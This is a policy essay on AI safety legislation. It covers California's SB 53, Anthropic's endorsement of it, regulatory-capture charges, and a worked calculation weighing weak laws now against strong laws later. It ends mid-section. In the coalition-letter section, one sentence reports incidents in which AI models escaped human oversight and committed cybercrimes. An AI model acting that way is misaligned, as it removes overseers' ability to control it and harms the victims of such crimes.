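Few legislators can judge whether a published safety plan would protect adequately against an AI-assisted biological attack, so they rely partly on who is satisfied with a bill. When a company that has warned of catastrophe for years endorses a bill, a legislator could reasonably conclude that it is enough to prevent one and that the people asking for more are extreme. The endorsement then makes the weak bill more likely to pass and a stronger one harder to justify later.

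Anthropic's support for SB 53 was visible enough to have this effect. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that the Assembly committee named among the bill's supporters, and OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53* called the endorsement "a rare and major win" at a time when large trade groups were lobbying against the bill.

Anthropic said in the same statement that the bill should go further, which weakens the signal. But the gaps it listed did not include the lack of outside evaluators, whom an earlier version of the bill had required developers to hire. A legislator who read the statement would have had no reason to think that Anthropic considered audits essential. Nine months later, Amodei was calling for mandatory outside testing.

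Legislators elsewhere may also copy what a company has approved, though they may not end up adopting it. By the time Washington's facial recognition bill became law, legislators in California, Idaho, Maryland and South Dakota had introduced bills that matched it word for word in places, according to ETCentric's *Washington Inks Facial Recognition Law Backed by Microsoft*. The Idaho sponsor had asked Microsoft for a draft of the Washington bill to start from. But none of these bills had advanced when ETCentric reported on them, and Hawaii, where a Microsoft lobbyist had circulated the same text, was considering a moratorium instead.

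Dickens was writing about advocacy groups, and his concession applies only partly to companies. An advocacy group's signature is one of many, and everybody knows the group wants more. A frontier developer's support is rarer, and legislators can take it as a sign of what the industry will tolerate. The developer can also bargain with its support, which most advocacy groups cannot do. SB 53 had no rival bill, but while the evaluator requirement was still in the text, legislators were choosing between a weaker and a stronger version of the bill.

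On the other hand, a company with more influence can also do more good by speaking up, so its influence is not in itself a reason to keep quiet. Newsom had already vetoed one AI safety bill, and support from a company that the new bill would regulate made a second veto harder to defend. In the last days of a session, when the text is settled and no stronger bill is waiting, Dickens's concession applies to a company nearly as well as to an advocacy group. It applies poorly while the terms are still open, and even more poorly when a stricter bill is competing for the same votes, as in Washington State.

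### The coalition letter to the Senate

In September 2026 a large group of advocates told the Senate what a federal law would have to contain. Senators from both parties were then negotiating an AI safety bill, and Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that they were split over how far to go. They were considering a "duty of care", under which the Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models, but it would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

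Twenty organisations and five individuals signed the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published on 16 September. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund signed, as one would expect, but so did Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. They set three minimum terms:

- The government, and not the companies, sets safety standards for advanced AI, and the standards are mandatory and enforceable.
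- Independent auditors examine advanced models, whether or not the developer agrees.
- Federal law is a floor, so states can add rules of their own.

The signatories cited several whistleblowers' accounts and that summer's incidents, in which AI models had escaped human oversight and even committed cybercrimes. They welcomed the companies' recent voluntary commitments to transparency but argued that these would provide only as much transparency as the companies allowed.

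These are demanding terms. Taken literally, they rule out even the FRONTIER Act, because its preemption is a ceiling and not a floor.

Some of the signatories had previously backed laws that fall well short of what they now ask for. Encode and the Secure AI Project had sponsored SB 53, and Alex Bores, who signed as an individual, wrote the RAISE Act. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because advocates have good reason to ask more of a federal law. It may override state laws, whereas a state transparency law leaves every other state free to do better. The summer's incidents had also strengthened the advocates' position.

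The letter does not say what the signatories would do about a bill that met only one or two of the terms, a choice that anyone who holds out must eventually face. Eight days after the letter, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. That measure alone would not meet the coalition's minimum, but by Salib's test, rejecting it would make sense only if legislators were likely to offer something better.

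### Endorsing a weak bill and campaigning for a strong one

The most common reply to the case for holding out is that one can back a weaker law now and still push for a stronger one later. Encode and the Secure AI Project helped pass a transparency law in 2025 and demanded binding standards in 2026. A company can do the same, but people have more reason to doubt that it wants the stronger law, because it may benefit if that law never passes. Whether they should believe the company depends on the bill and how the company behaves.

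To be worth backing, a weak law has to leave room for stronger rules later. California's SB 53 does, except at the city and county level. A federal law that barred stricter state rules would not, unless it let a regulator tighten the federal rules over time.

When the company endorses the bill, it also has to say what is missing and name specific rules that would burden the company itself. If it asks for an audit that could delay its own next model, it tells legislators that the bill is not enough. That request is also harder to dismiss as public relations than a call for "further progress", which requires nothing of the company.

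A company that backs a weak law also has to support a stricter bill, or at least not fight it, when somebody introduces one. Microsoft fought one in Washington State. A company that lobbies against the stricter bill is using the weak law as a substitute for it, whatever it says publicly.

A company should ask for the same rules in private as it does in public. This became an issue for Anthropic in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been sharing with congressional offices. Safety advocates attacked the draft as too weak. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that it did not include everything the company ultimately wanted in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that nobody circulates their ideal bill, but objected that lawmakers would use the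 draft as a "template or anchor". If he is right, a company that plans to ask for stronger rules later has to ask for more in its first draft.

Anthropic's record on SB 53 is mixed by these standards. It backed a law that other states could improve on, and it named some of the law's gaps, though not the lack of audits. In June 2026 it called for powers to block releases and asked Congress to leave state laws in place until a strong federal law passed (Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Those requests make the endorsement look more like a first step than it did at the time. But in September 2025, legislators had only the company's assurance that it would keep pushing. It could have made a more specific commitment, such as promising to support an audit bill in the next session.

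## The case against early laws, and the charge of regulatory capture

The companies and advocates described so far want a law soon, but others see no need to hurry. The day after Newsom signed SB 53, the law academics Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argued in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that "time is not of the essence". They wrote that legislators are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting too long, and that doing nothing may be the best option. A developer that accepts this argument should stay out of the campaign for an early law, even if it already does everything the law would require.

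### Mistakes that outlast the technology

The academics Dickinson and Frazier worry mainly that statutes are "sticky". Once a law is in force, companies reorganise around it, and people whose work depends on it have a reason to defend it. Legislators then leave it alone even if it works badly. Dickinson and Frazier compare legislating for a technology that changes as fast as AI to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake".

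One example used against early laws is a California rule on the flammability of furniture. It effectively became a national standard, and flame retardants that may be toxic ended up in furniture across the country. California adopted its open-flame test for furniture foam in 1975 and did not replace it until 2013, so this was certainly a lasting mistake. But the rule required products to pass a specific test, and SB 53 sets no such test for AI models. The example is therefore a stronger argument against the binding rules that some advocates want companies to hold out for than against SB 53.

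Their other example is closer to SB 53. US federal agencies must write environmental impact statements for major projects, which Dickinson and Frazier say cost $250,000 to $2 million each. The government's auditors found little information on whether the process is worth it. Dickinson and Frazier argue that if a government demands reports without employing people who can evaluate them, it gets only the appearance of oversight. This is a fair worry about California, where the office that receives the incident reports and risk summaries specialises in emergency response.

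They also object to computing thresholds. Legislators meant the thresholds in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act to pick out a few exceptional models, but ordinary models will exceed them as computing gets cheaper. Anthropic had the opposite complaint about SB 53's threshold, that it might miss dangerous models trained with less computing power, and the same threshold could have both faults.

If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier want them to use three devices:

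- A sunset clause makes the law expire unless legislators renew it on the evidence.
- A sunrise clause delays the law until the government is able to enforce it.
- A retrospective review checks whether the law reduced the harm it was aimed at.

SB 53 provides for yearly advice on its definitions but has no expiry date. A developer that feared premature rules could have offered its support in return for one. (The price would be that opponents could later kill the law by simply not renewing it.)

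Dickinson and Frazier doubt that legislators will use these devices, so they prefer to rely on the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. When an autonomous system injures someone, a court can ask the usual questions about defective design, missing warnings and negligence, and the lawsuit brings out facts that no legislature could have anticipated. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, took a similar position in September 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he wanted product liability rather than an approval regime to discipline AI companies.

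Liability works well enough when injuries are frequent and small, because companies learn from the early cases, but it works badly for an event that kills thousands. The first lawsuit would come after the catastrophe, and the damages could exceed everything the company owns, so the prospect of paying them deters the company less than it should. Dickinson and Frazier allow for "targeted, temporary statutes" where new systemic risks emerge, which puts them closer to SB 53's supporters than their tone suggests.

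The advice to study AI before regulating it has a similar difficulty, since somebody has to supply the information. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, noted that AI companies have no clear business interest in disclosing certain facts about how they train models that are probably essential to governing AI better. A transparency law is one way to get those facts. The argument that we know too little to regulate is therefore much stronger against a law that prescribes how companies make models safe than against one that requires them to publish what they do.

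### The Collingridge dilemma

The disagreement about timing is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, he wrote, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the harm, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early years of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

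Opponents of early laws rely on the first half of the dilemma. Dickinson and Frazier don't mention Collingridge, but their main concern is rules written before anyone understands the problem. Supporters rely on the second half, as Bommasani and colleagues did when they described how the internet became commercial before anyone had secured it, and as Anthropic did when it endorsed SB 53, writing that the real choice was whether to develop AI governance "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow".

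Amodei accepts both halves of the dilemma. He warned in a January 2026 essay, which Frazier quotes approvingly, that legislators can easily regulate the wrong things while AI is changing so fast. In June he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The dilemma therefore can't settle whether to legislate now, because it gives reasons to regret both acting and waiting.

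Collingridge's own advice was to prefer decisions whose errors people can detect early and correct easily. A disclosure law does fairly well by this standard. If it proves useless, companies will have wasted some money on reports, and the legislature can repeal it, though perhaps slowly. Some consequences of having no law are permanent, since a developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights can't get them back.

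Dickinson and Frazier could reasonably reply that nobody sees the product a law prevented. A legislature may never discover that kind of error, which grows as rules get stricter. The value of waiting then depends on how quickly knowledge improves and how soon serious harm might come, and can partly be calculated.

### One country, many state laws

While legislators were considering the state bills, companies talked less about ignorance than about who should make the rules. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It wanted federal policy instead of "a patchwork of state laws". Google registered as "oppose unless amended", and Meta registered "concerns". Meta's main complaint was that developers would hesitate to release models openly if they could be liable for what other people did with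 them.

Trade groups also opposed New York's RAISE Act, among them Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Google, Meta and OpenAI all favoured federal preemption of state AI laws. Meta softened its tone after SB 53 passed the legislature, calling the bill a step in the right direction that still had room for improvement.

Dickinson and Frazier describe "a patchwork of 50 sticky statutes" as one of the worst outcomes. They also fear that one large state will set the rules for the whole country, as California did for furniture. Different laws could lead to each outcome, but a single law is unlikely to lead to both, because if every company follows California's rule, they all face the same requirements.

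The burden of state laws also depends on whether they conflict or merely differ. New York's deadline for incident reports is shorter than California's, for example, but a company that meets New York's satisfies both. The burden would be worse if one state required something that another prohibited, or if a dozen states each required an audit by their own approved auditor. So far the frontier laws have been similar enough to avoid these problems.

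Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, defends the variety of state laws in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*. He concedes that following rules in several states carries real costs, but calls them "a rounding error" for the few rich companies that a law like SB 53 covers. He has seen no systematic evidence that state AI laws have slowed innovation. He also thinks several legislatures working at once will cover more ground than Congress would alone, especially since Congress has failed to pass a general privacy law in the life of the internet.

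His reply is convincing for frontier laws but less so for the many state AI laws that reach small companies. Legislators in Utah and Washington, for instance, wanted AI companion services to remind users repeatedly, sometimes as often as every hour, that they were talking to a machine. Frazier thinks people might learn to ignore such notices. A small company can reasonably object to having to build a different reminder for each state, but that objection doesn't apply to SB 53.

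### The charge that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals

The objections so far treat a company that backs an early law as mistaken, but Sacks accuses Anthropic of backing regulation out of self-interest. On 14 October 2025, while he was still AI czar, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, repeated the charge, arguing that more regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors.

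Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies than on large ones. If a law required documents, tests and legal advice costing every company $2 million a year (an invented figure), a startup with $5 million in revenue would spend 40 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with $500 million would spend 0.4 per cent. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*), so it would spend about 0.003 per cent. The expense could force the startup to close but would barely affect Anthropic. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, after a 1983 article by Steven Salop and David Scheffman.

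SB 53 mostly blocks this mechanism. The startup in the example pays nothing unless it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, which takes at least tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing. Even then, it escapes the heaviest duties until its revenue passes $500 million. Amodei (2025) answered Sacks's post a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, pointing to this exemption and adding that Anthropic had proposed an early version of it. A month earlier, he had told KQED that the company didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it.

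Amodei slightly overstated the exemption in August 2026 by writing that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below a certain size. Smaller frontier developers still have some reporting duties under SB 53, though they face no fines. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model and still have revenue below the threshold.

Frazier reports that startups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them from the burden of regulation. He gives no figures, but the burden could reach startups indirectly, for instance if a large developer charged more for access to its models or asked the companies building on them for extra paperwork. He sensibly suggests that legislators look at what companies actually experience, which would be easy to do.

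In the example, a company just above the threshold, with $500 million in revenue, bears a burden about 130 times as heavy as Anthropic's relative to its size. Such a company might grow into a serious competitor. At 0.4 per cent of revenue, the burden is unlikely to stop it, but that would rise to 4 per cent if audits and outside testing raised the cost to $20 million.

### Anthropic's larger proposals

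Sacks later criticized the federal rules that Anthropic has proposed since June 2026. In October he wrote that a draft bill the company was circulating would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he objected that a threshold of 10^25 operations was about a hundred times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He wrote that compliance would mean "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that the same rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use, in remarks quoted in VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026).

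The threshold is indeed low, a tenth of California's. But Amodei's June proposal covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A small company with a custom model would neither earn nor spend that much. Sacks's word "eventually" is easier to defend, because as computing gets cheaper and AI revenue grows, more ordinary software companies will meet both conditions unless the law lets someone raise the thresholds.

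Exempting small companies can make a law fairer to competitors, but it also means the law covers fewer small models. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about these models, especially ones that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

In his replies, Amodei also wrote in 2025 that damaging startups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. This is a good answer for startups that build products on Claude, but not for a startup that wants to train its own model and take Claude's customers.

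By August 2026 he was making a stronger claim, that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". For example, Anthropic favoured stricter tests for the most advanced models than for less advanced ones. In November he proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If the rule applied only at the frontier, it would delay the leader while its competitors caught up.

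Critics who want more regulation are also suspicious of Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company can gain from a slowdown that holds every company in its current place, but it loses from one that restrains only the leader. Amodei describes a slowdown that restrains only the leader, but legislators could easily write one that keeps the leader ahead.

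Critics of the October draft disagree about what Anthropic is after. Sacks thought it would overregulate Anthropic's competitors, burdening most of Silicon Valley. Hashim complained that the same draft regulated Anthropic too little, and that it read like the company's business interests "winning out over its purported safety concerns". Both criticisms could be true of a bill that required expensive paperwork but included only weak powers to stop a dangerous release.

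Kahn accepts that large companies find rules easier to follow, but doubts that this is much of an argument against regulation. Restaurant chains cope with food safety law better than family cafés do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and its diners are better off with the law. By that reasoning, an advantage for large firms is a drawback to weigh against a rule's benefits, and even a small advantage would be too much if the rule had hardly any benefits.

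### Why companies support rules that bind them

Fixed costs don't fully explain which developers support regulation. They favor the largest developers, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the large companies divided again in 2026, over a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Research on climate policy better explains why companies of similar size disagree.

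In *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), Amanda Kennard argued that some firms support climate regulation that will cost them money because they can gain if it costs their competitors more. A power company that burns mostly gas, for example, might welcome a carbon price because its coal-burning competitor would pay more per unit of electricity. This advantage comes from being better prepared, and a firm needn't be large to have it.

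This fits Anthropic rather well. It already published most of what SB 53 would require, so the law would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. Revenue thresholds don't protect against this form of the charge, because the competitors in question are also very large. The stakes are much smaller than in Kennard's case, though, because a carbon price can decide which power stations make money, while the expense of writing a safety framework is negligible for a company like Google.

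Jonas Meckling's *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (2015) argues that a firm's strategy depends both on how a rule would distribute costs and on how likely the firm thinks regulation is. A firm that expects to lose from a rule will fight it while there is still hope of stopping it. Once some rule looks inevitable, the same firm may hedge by supporting a compromise to keep its costs down and make sure that competitors pay as well.

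OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported the Illinois audits in 2026. This looks like hedging, but it would look much the same if the company had changed its mind about the danger, and in November 2026 two of its founders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. For legislators, this means that a company that starts supporting a bill may only have concluded that the bill, or something like it, will pass.

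### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

The best-documented case of a company seeking its own regulation is that of Philip Morris, the tobacco company. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone read its internal documents to find out why it had begun to ask for federal oversight (*Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco*, 2005). They found that its bad public image was hurting its share price, its political influence and its employees' morale. The company hoped regulation would make it look legitimate and responsible, and improve its position in lawsuits.

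In 2009, Congress passed a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco products, restricted advertising and required the agency's clearance for most new products. Philip Morris, which sold about half the cigarettes in the United States, supported the law. Its competitors opposed it and called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after the company's main brand. They had a point, because a brand that can't advertise or launch new products has trouble winning smokers away from the market leader.

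Yet the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other health groups also supported the law, because it gave the government new powers over cigarettes. Philip Morris's motives were a reason to read the text with suspicion, but they did not make the law bad.

The comparison with AI is loose. Researchers know what Philip Morris wanted because lawsuits made its internal documents public, but nobody outside Anthropic has a similar record of its reasoning. By 2009 the harm from smoking had been beyond doubt for decades, and cigarette sales were falling. AI companies compete in a young market where the leader changes often, so a company that tried to preserve the current ranking might end up stuck in second place.

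Unlike the tobacco act, SB 53 restricts neither advertising nor the launch of new models, so it gives the largest companies none of the protection that Philip Morris's competitors complained of. A law that required government clearance before a release would be closer to the tobacco act. Sacks mocked the idea of "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license drivers, and predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". The capture charge is therefore more serious against the binding rules that Anthropic now wants than against the modest law it endorsed in 2025. How much such rules protected Anthropic would depend largely on whether its challengers had to go through the same testing and approval.

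## When a weak law now beats a strong law later: a worked calculation

Anthropic and Michael Dickens both preferred SB 53 to no law, and both wanted stronger rules. They disagree about whether to work first for a law like SB 53 or for the stronger rules. A simple calculation can show which assumptions lead to each choice. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a weak law brings 1 unit of benefit each year it is in force, and a strong law brings 5. The weak law passes now if the company backs it. The strong law can pass at the start of any year after the first, and then stays in force. Its yearly chance of passing is q0 if there is no weak law and q1 if there is one. Benefits count over a horizon of H years.

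If the yearly chance is q, the chance that the strong law is in force in year t is 1 − (1 − q)^(t − 1). With q at 20 per cent, that is zero in the first year, 20 per cent in the second and 36 per cent in the third. Adding up the years gives the average time the strong law is in force:

S(q) = H − (1 − (1 − q)^H)/q, with S(0) = 0

Over three years at 20 per cent, S is 0.56 years. Holding out is worth 5 × S(q0). Taking the weak law is worth H + 4 × S(q1), because every year is worth at least 1 and each year under the strong law is worth 4 more.

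| Choice | Value over 3 years | Value over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out (q0 = 20 per cent) | 2.8 | 27.7 |
| Take the weak law, and q1 stays at 20 per cent | 5.2 | 32.1 |
| Take the weak law, and q1 falls to 5 per cent | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| Take the weak law, and q1 falls to zero | 3.0 | 10.0 |

Over three years, the weak law does better in every row, even if it rules out a strong law. Over ten years, it does better only if q1, the yearly chance of passing the strong law once the weak one is in place, is above about 14 per cent. A company with a ten-year horizon should therefore refuse to back a weak law that cuts the yearly chance from 20 per cent to 10.

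### How fragile the three-year result is

In this calculation, a weak law that makes a strong one less likely is the better choice only when time is very short. With four years left, holding out for the strong law is worth 5.2, while a weak law that blocks it for good is worth 4.0. Even a weak law that only lowers the chance of a strong one to 5 per cent is worth slightly less than holding out.

The result also depends on when the danger comes. The calculation counts every year equally, but AI systems are becoming more capable, so the third year may be much more dangerous than the first. If only the third year matters, holding out gives a 36 per cent chance of a law worth 5, or 1.8 on average, while a weak law that blocks the strong one gives 1.0. The short horizon then no longer favours the weak law, because passing it earlier adds no benefit. This is close to Dickens's worry about extinction,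 which weak rules would probably not prevent however early they passed.

The weak law's yearly benefit matters just as much. If it is 0.2 instead of 1, a weak law that blocks the strong one is worth only 0.6 over three years, against 2.8 for holding out. The weak law is still worth taking if q1 stays at 20 per cent, but not if q1 drops below about 16 per cent. Someone who thinks that published safety frameworks achieve almost nothing can therefore expect disaster within three years and still sensibly hold out. The results of transparency laws so far give some indication of whether 0.2 or 1 is the better estimate.

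The case for a weak law is stronger when the strong law is unlikely to pass, because blocking it then loses little. If the strong law has a 5 per cent chance of passing each year even without a weak law, holding out for ten years is worth 9.9, while a weak law that blocks it completely is worth 10.0.

### Why a first law might change the chances of a second

*Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2017) models bargaining in which "today's policy agreement becomes tomorrow's status quo" and nobody knows who will hold power later. In the model, the politician who controls the agenda sometimes does best by taking less than she could get now. In the calculation above, a legislator with no AI law gains 5 from the strong bill, but one who already has the weak law gains only 4 and may fight less hard for it. On the other hand, the weak law may uncover problems that create demand for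 the strong one, which would make q1 higher than q0. If q1 were 30 per cent, taking the weak law would be worth 37.0 over ten years.

This possibility complicates the common advice to accept a weak law because it is better than none. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, favours light rules that prepare governments to regulate later. Bullock (2026) conceded that people who want stricter rules may find this inadequate, but argued that they should still prefer it to the status quo. The ten-year figures show that a weak law can be better than no law in every year and still be the worse choice, if a strong law would otherwise have passed in one of those years. We can't tell from this calculation whether weak laws do lead to stronger ones, which is a question for the historical record.

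### The value of waiting

Opponents of early laws also argue that legislators who wait will know more. Economists developed this idea, known as option value, for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a natural area that could be developed now or later but not restored afterwards. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

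The reason is that a planner who leaves the forest standing can still build the road next year, but one who builds the road can't bring back the forest. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses the value of keeping the choice open as

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where A and B are the future benefits of preserving and developing the land, and E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the benefit of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the benefit of choosing beforehand. The difference is never negative.

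The same reasoning applies to a strict AI rule. Suppose the rule is equally likely to do 5 units of good a year or 4 units of harm, and legislators will find out which after one year. If they adopt it now and can never repeal it, they can expect 0.5 units of good a year, or 1.0 over two years. If they wait a year and adopt it only if it turns out to be good, they can expect 2.5. But if they could adopt it now and repeal it without cost after a year, they could expect 3.0, which is better than waiting, so the case for delay depends on the rule being hard to undo.

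In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) of the free-market American Enterprise Institute used this theory to argue against passing AI bills for now. He pointed out that regulators who wait can still act later, and that more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on AI. He also wrote that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". That is close to an argument for mandatory incident reports, although he wanted the federal government to handle such risks.

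Waiting has value only if people learn something in the meantime. Fisher stresses this point, and *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes it too. Legislators with no right to see a company's test results may learn little from waiting a year.

Option value can also support an early disclosure law. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to collect information and hire experts, since a competent agency takes years to build. They support transparency laws like SB 53, followed by audits. They argue that a government that starts preparing only when the danger is obvious will have fewer options left. For a disclosure law, this is more persuasive than Rinehart's version, but it doesn't justify a detailed safety standard that might turn out to be wrong.

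### Is a bad law or a delay harder to undo?

Environmental economists found that irreversibility can be a reason to delay a rule or to adopt it early. A power station can't get back the money it spends on expensive equipment to comply, which favors waiting. But carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time and a damaged ecosystem may never recover, which favors acting sooner. Pindyck (1998) wrote in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that these effects "work in opposite directions", and that governments can usually begin with policies of limited scope instead of choosing between everything and nothing.

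Which effect is larger depends partly on how fast people learn. A chapter on climate policy in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, and that acting early becomes more valuable when learning is slow and a tipping point may be near. AI looks more like the second case. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe systems that improve rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. They call this an "evidence dilemma", which is much the same as Collingridge's dilemma.

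Some developers accept this reasoning for their own safety measures. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but for severe harms it rejects waiting for conclusive evidence as "not a viable option".

A state can undo an AI law within two years, as Colorado did. Governor Jared Polis signed a broad act on "high-risk" AI systems in May 2024, but "with reservations", warning that it needed refinement before it took effect (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026). The state postponed the start from February to June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). Polis then signed a narrower replacement on 14 May, weeks before the original would have applied (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced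 by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). But companies had not yet had to comply with the original, so its repeal is weak evidence about the "sticky" laws that worry Dickinson and Frazier.

Laws that take hold tend to last. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead counted 89 major repeals by Congress from 1877 to 2012, an average of 1.3 per Congress. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter*, a study of state referendums, put the half-life of a policy at about 50 years. It also found that passing a measure usually does far more than speed up its adoption by five years, which implies that a defeated measure often stays defeated. That may be less true of ordinary bills, which legislators can reintroduce the next session. Durability therefore makes it more harmful both to pass a bad law and to let a good one fail.

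A law can also become outdated without anyone repealing it. SB 1047 set a $100 million threshold for training costs. Winter and Bullock point out that within months of the bill's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, California would have needed another one to correct the threshold.

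Delaying a disclosure law like SB 53, which does fairly well by Collingridge's standard, looks like a harder mistake to undo than passing a flawed one, because nobody can go back and report an incident that went unrecorded. This is less clear for a strict licensing system, which could keep useful products off the market for years. A federal law that bars stricter state rules poses a different problem, because the states couldn't correct its mistakes.

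### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that both laws do good, which Sacks, Dickinson and Frazier would dispute. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the strong law does 5 units of harm a year instead of 5 units of good. Its average benefit falls to 1.7 a year, and holding out for ten years is worth 9.2. A weak law that blocks the strong law is slightly better, at 10.0. Someone who fears bad regulation might therefore back a weak law because it makes a strong one less likely. Brennan and her colleagues suspect the industry of doing this.

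The calculation also treats the two laws as fixed, but a frontier developer can change what legislators offer by asking for an audit requirement in return for its support, or by lobbying to remove one. If withholding its endorsement for a month could raise the weak law's benefit from 1 to 2, doing so would be better than either choice in the table. This is why it matters how bargaining produced the actual bills.

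One company also doesn't usually decide whether a bill passes. If Anthropic's endorsement raised SB 53's chances by 10 percentage points, its expected effect was only a tenth of the difference between having the law and not having it. That makes the decision less important, but it doesn't change which choice is better unless the endorsement also affects later bills' chances.

### The questions of fact

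The positions on early endorsement turn on six questions, and people who share the same values can disagree because they answer them differently:

1. How soon could serious harm come, and does the danger rise steeply before then? In 2024 Anthropic thought serious misuse might be one to three years away, while Winter and Bullock plan for transformative AI possibly arriving within ten.
2. How much does a disclosure law reduce the danger each year? Dickens expects less than Anthropic does.
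3. How likely is a strong law if the weak one fails? Salib saw no better bill on offer in 2025, but Hashim thought the summer of 2026 had made one possible.
4. Does passing the weak law raise or lower that chance? Amodei expects it to raise the chance, and Dickens worries that it could lower it.
5. How much damage would a mistaken rule do before legislators corrected it? Dickinson and Frazier think a great deal.
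6. Can the company improve the bill by holding back its support, or would legislators pass much the same text without it?

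## How bargaining shaped SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A company can improve a bill by withholding support only if someone who can stop the bill cares what the company thinks. In California and New York, that person is often the governor. California's Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later, and New York's Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after its sponsors agreed to rewrite it. In a simple model of this kind of bargaining from political economy, a company can weaken a bill's text and still make the resulting law stricter.

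### How strict a bill a governor will sign

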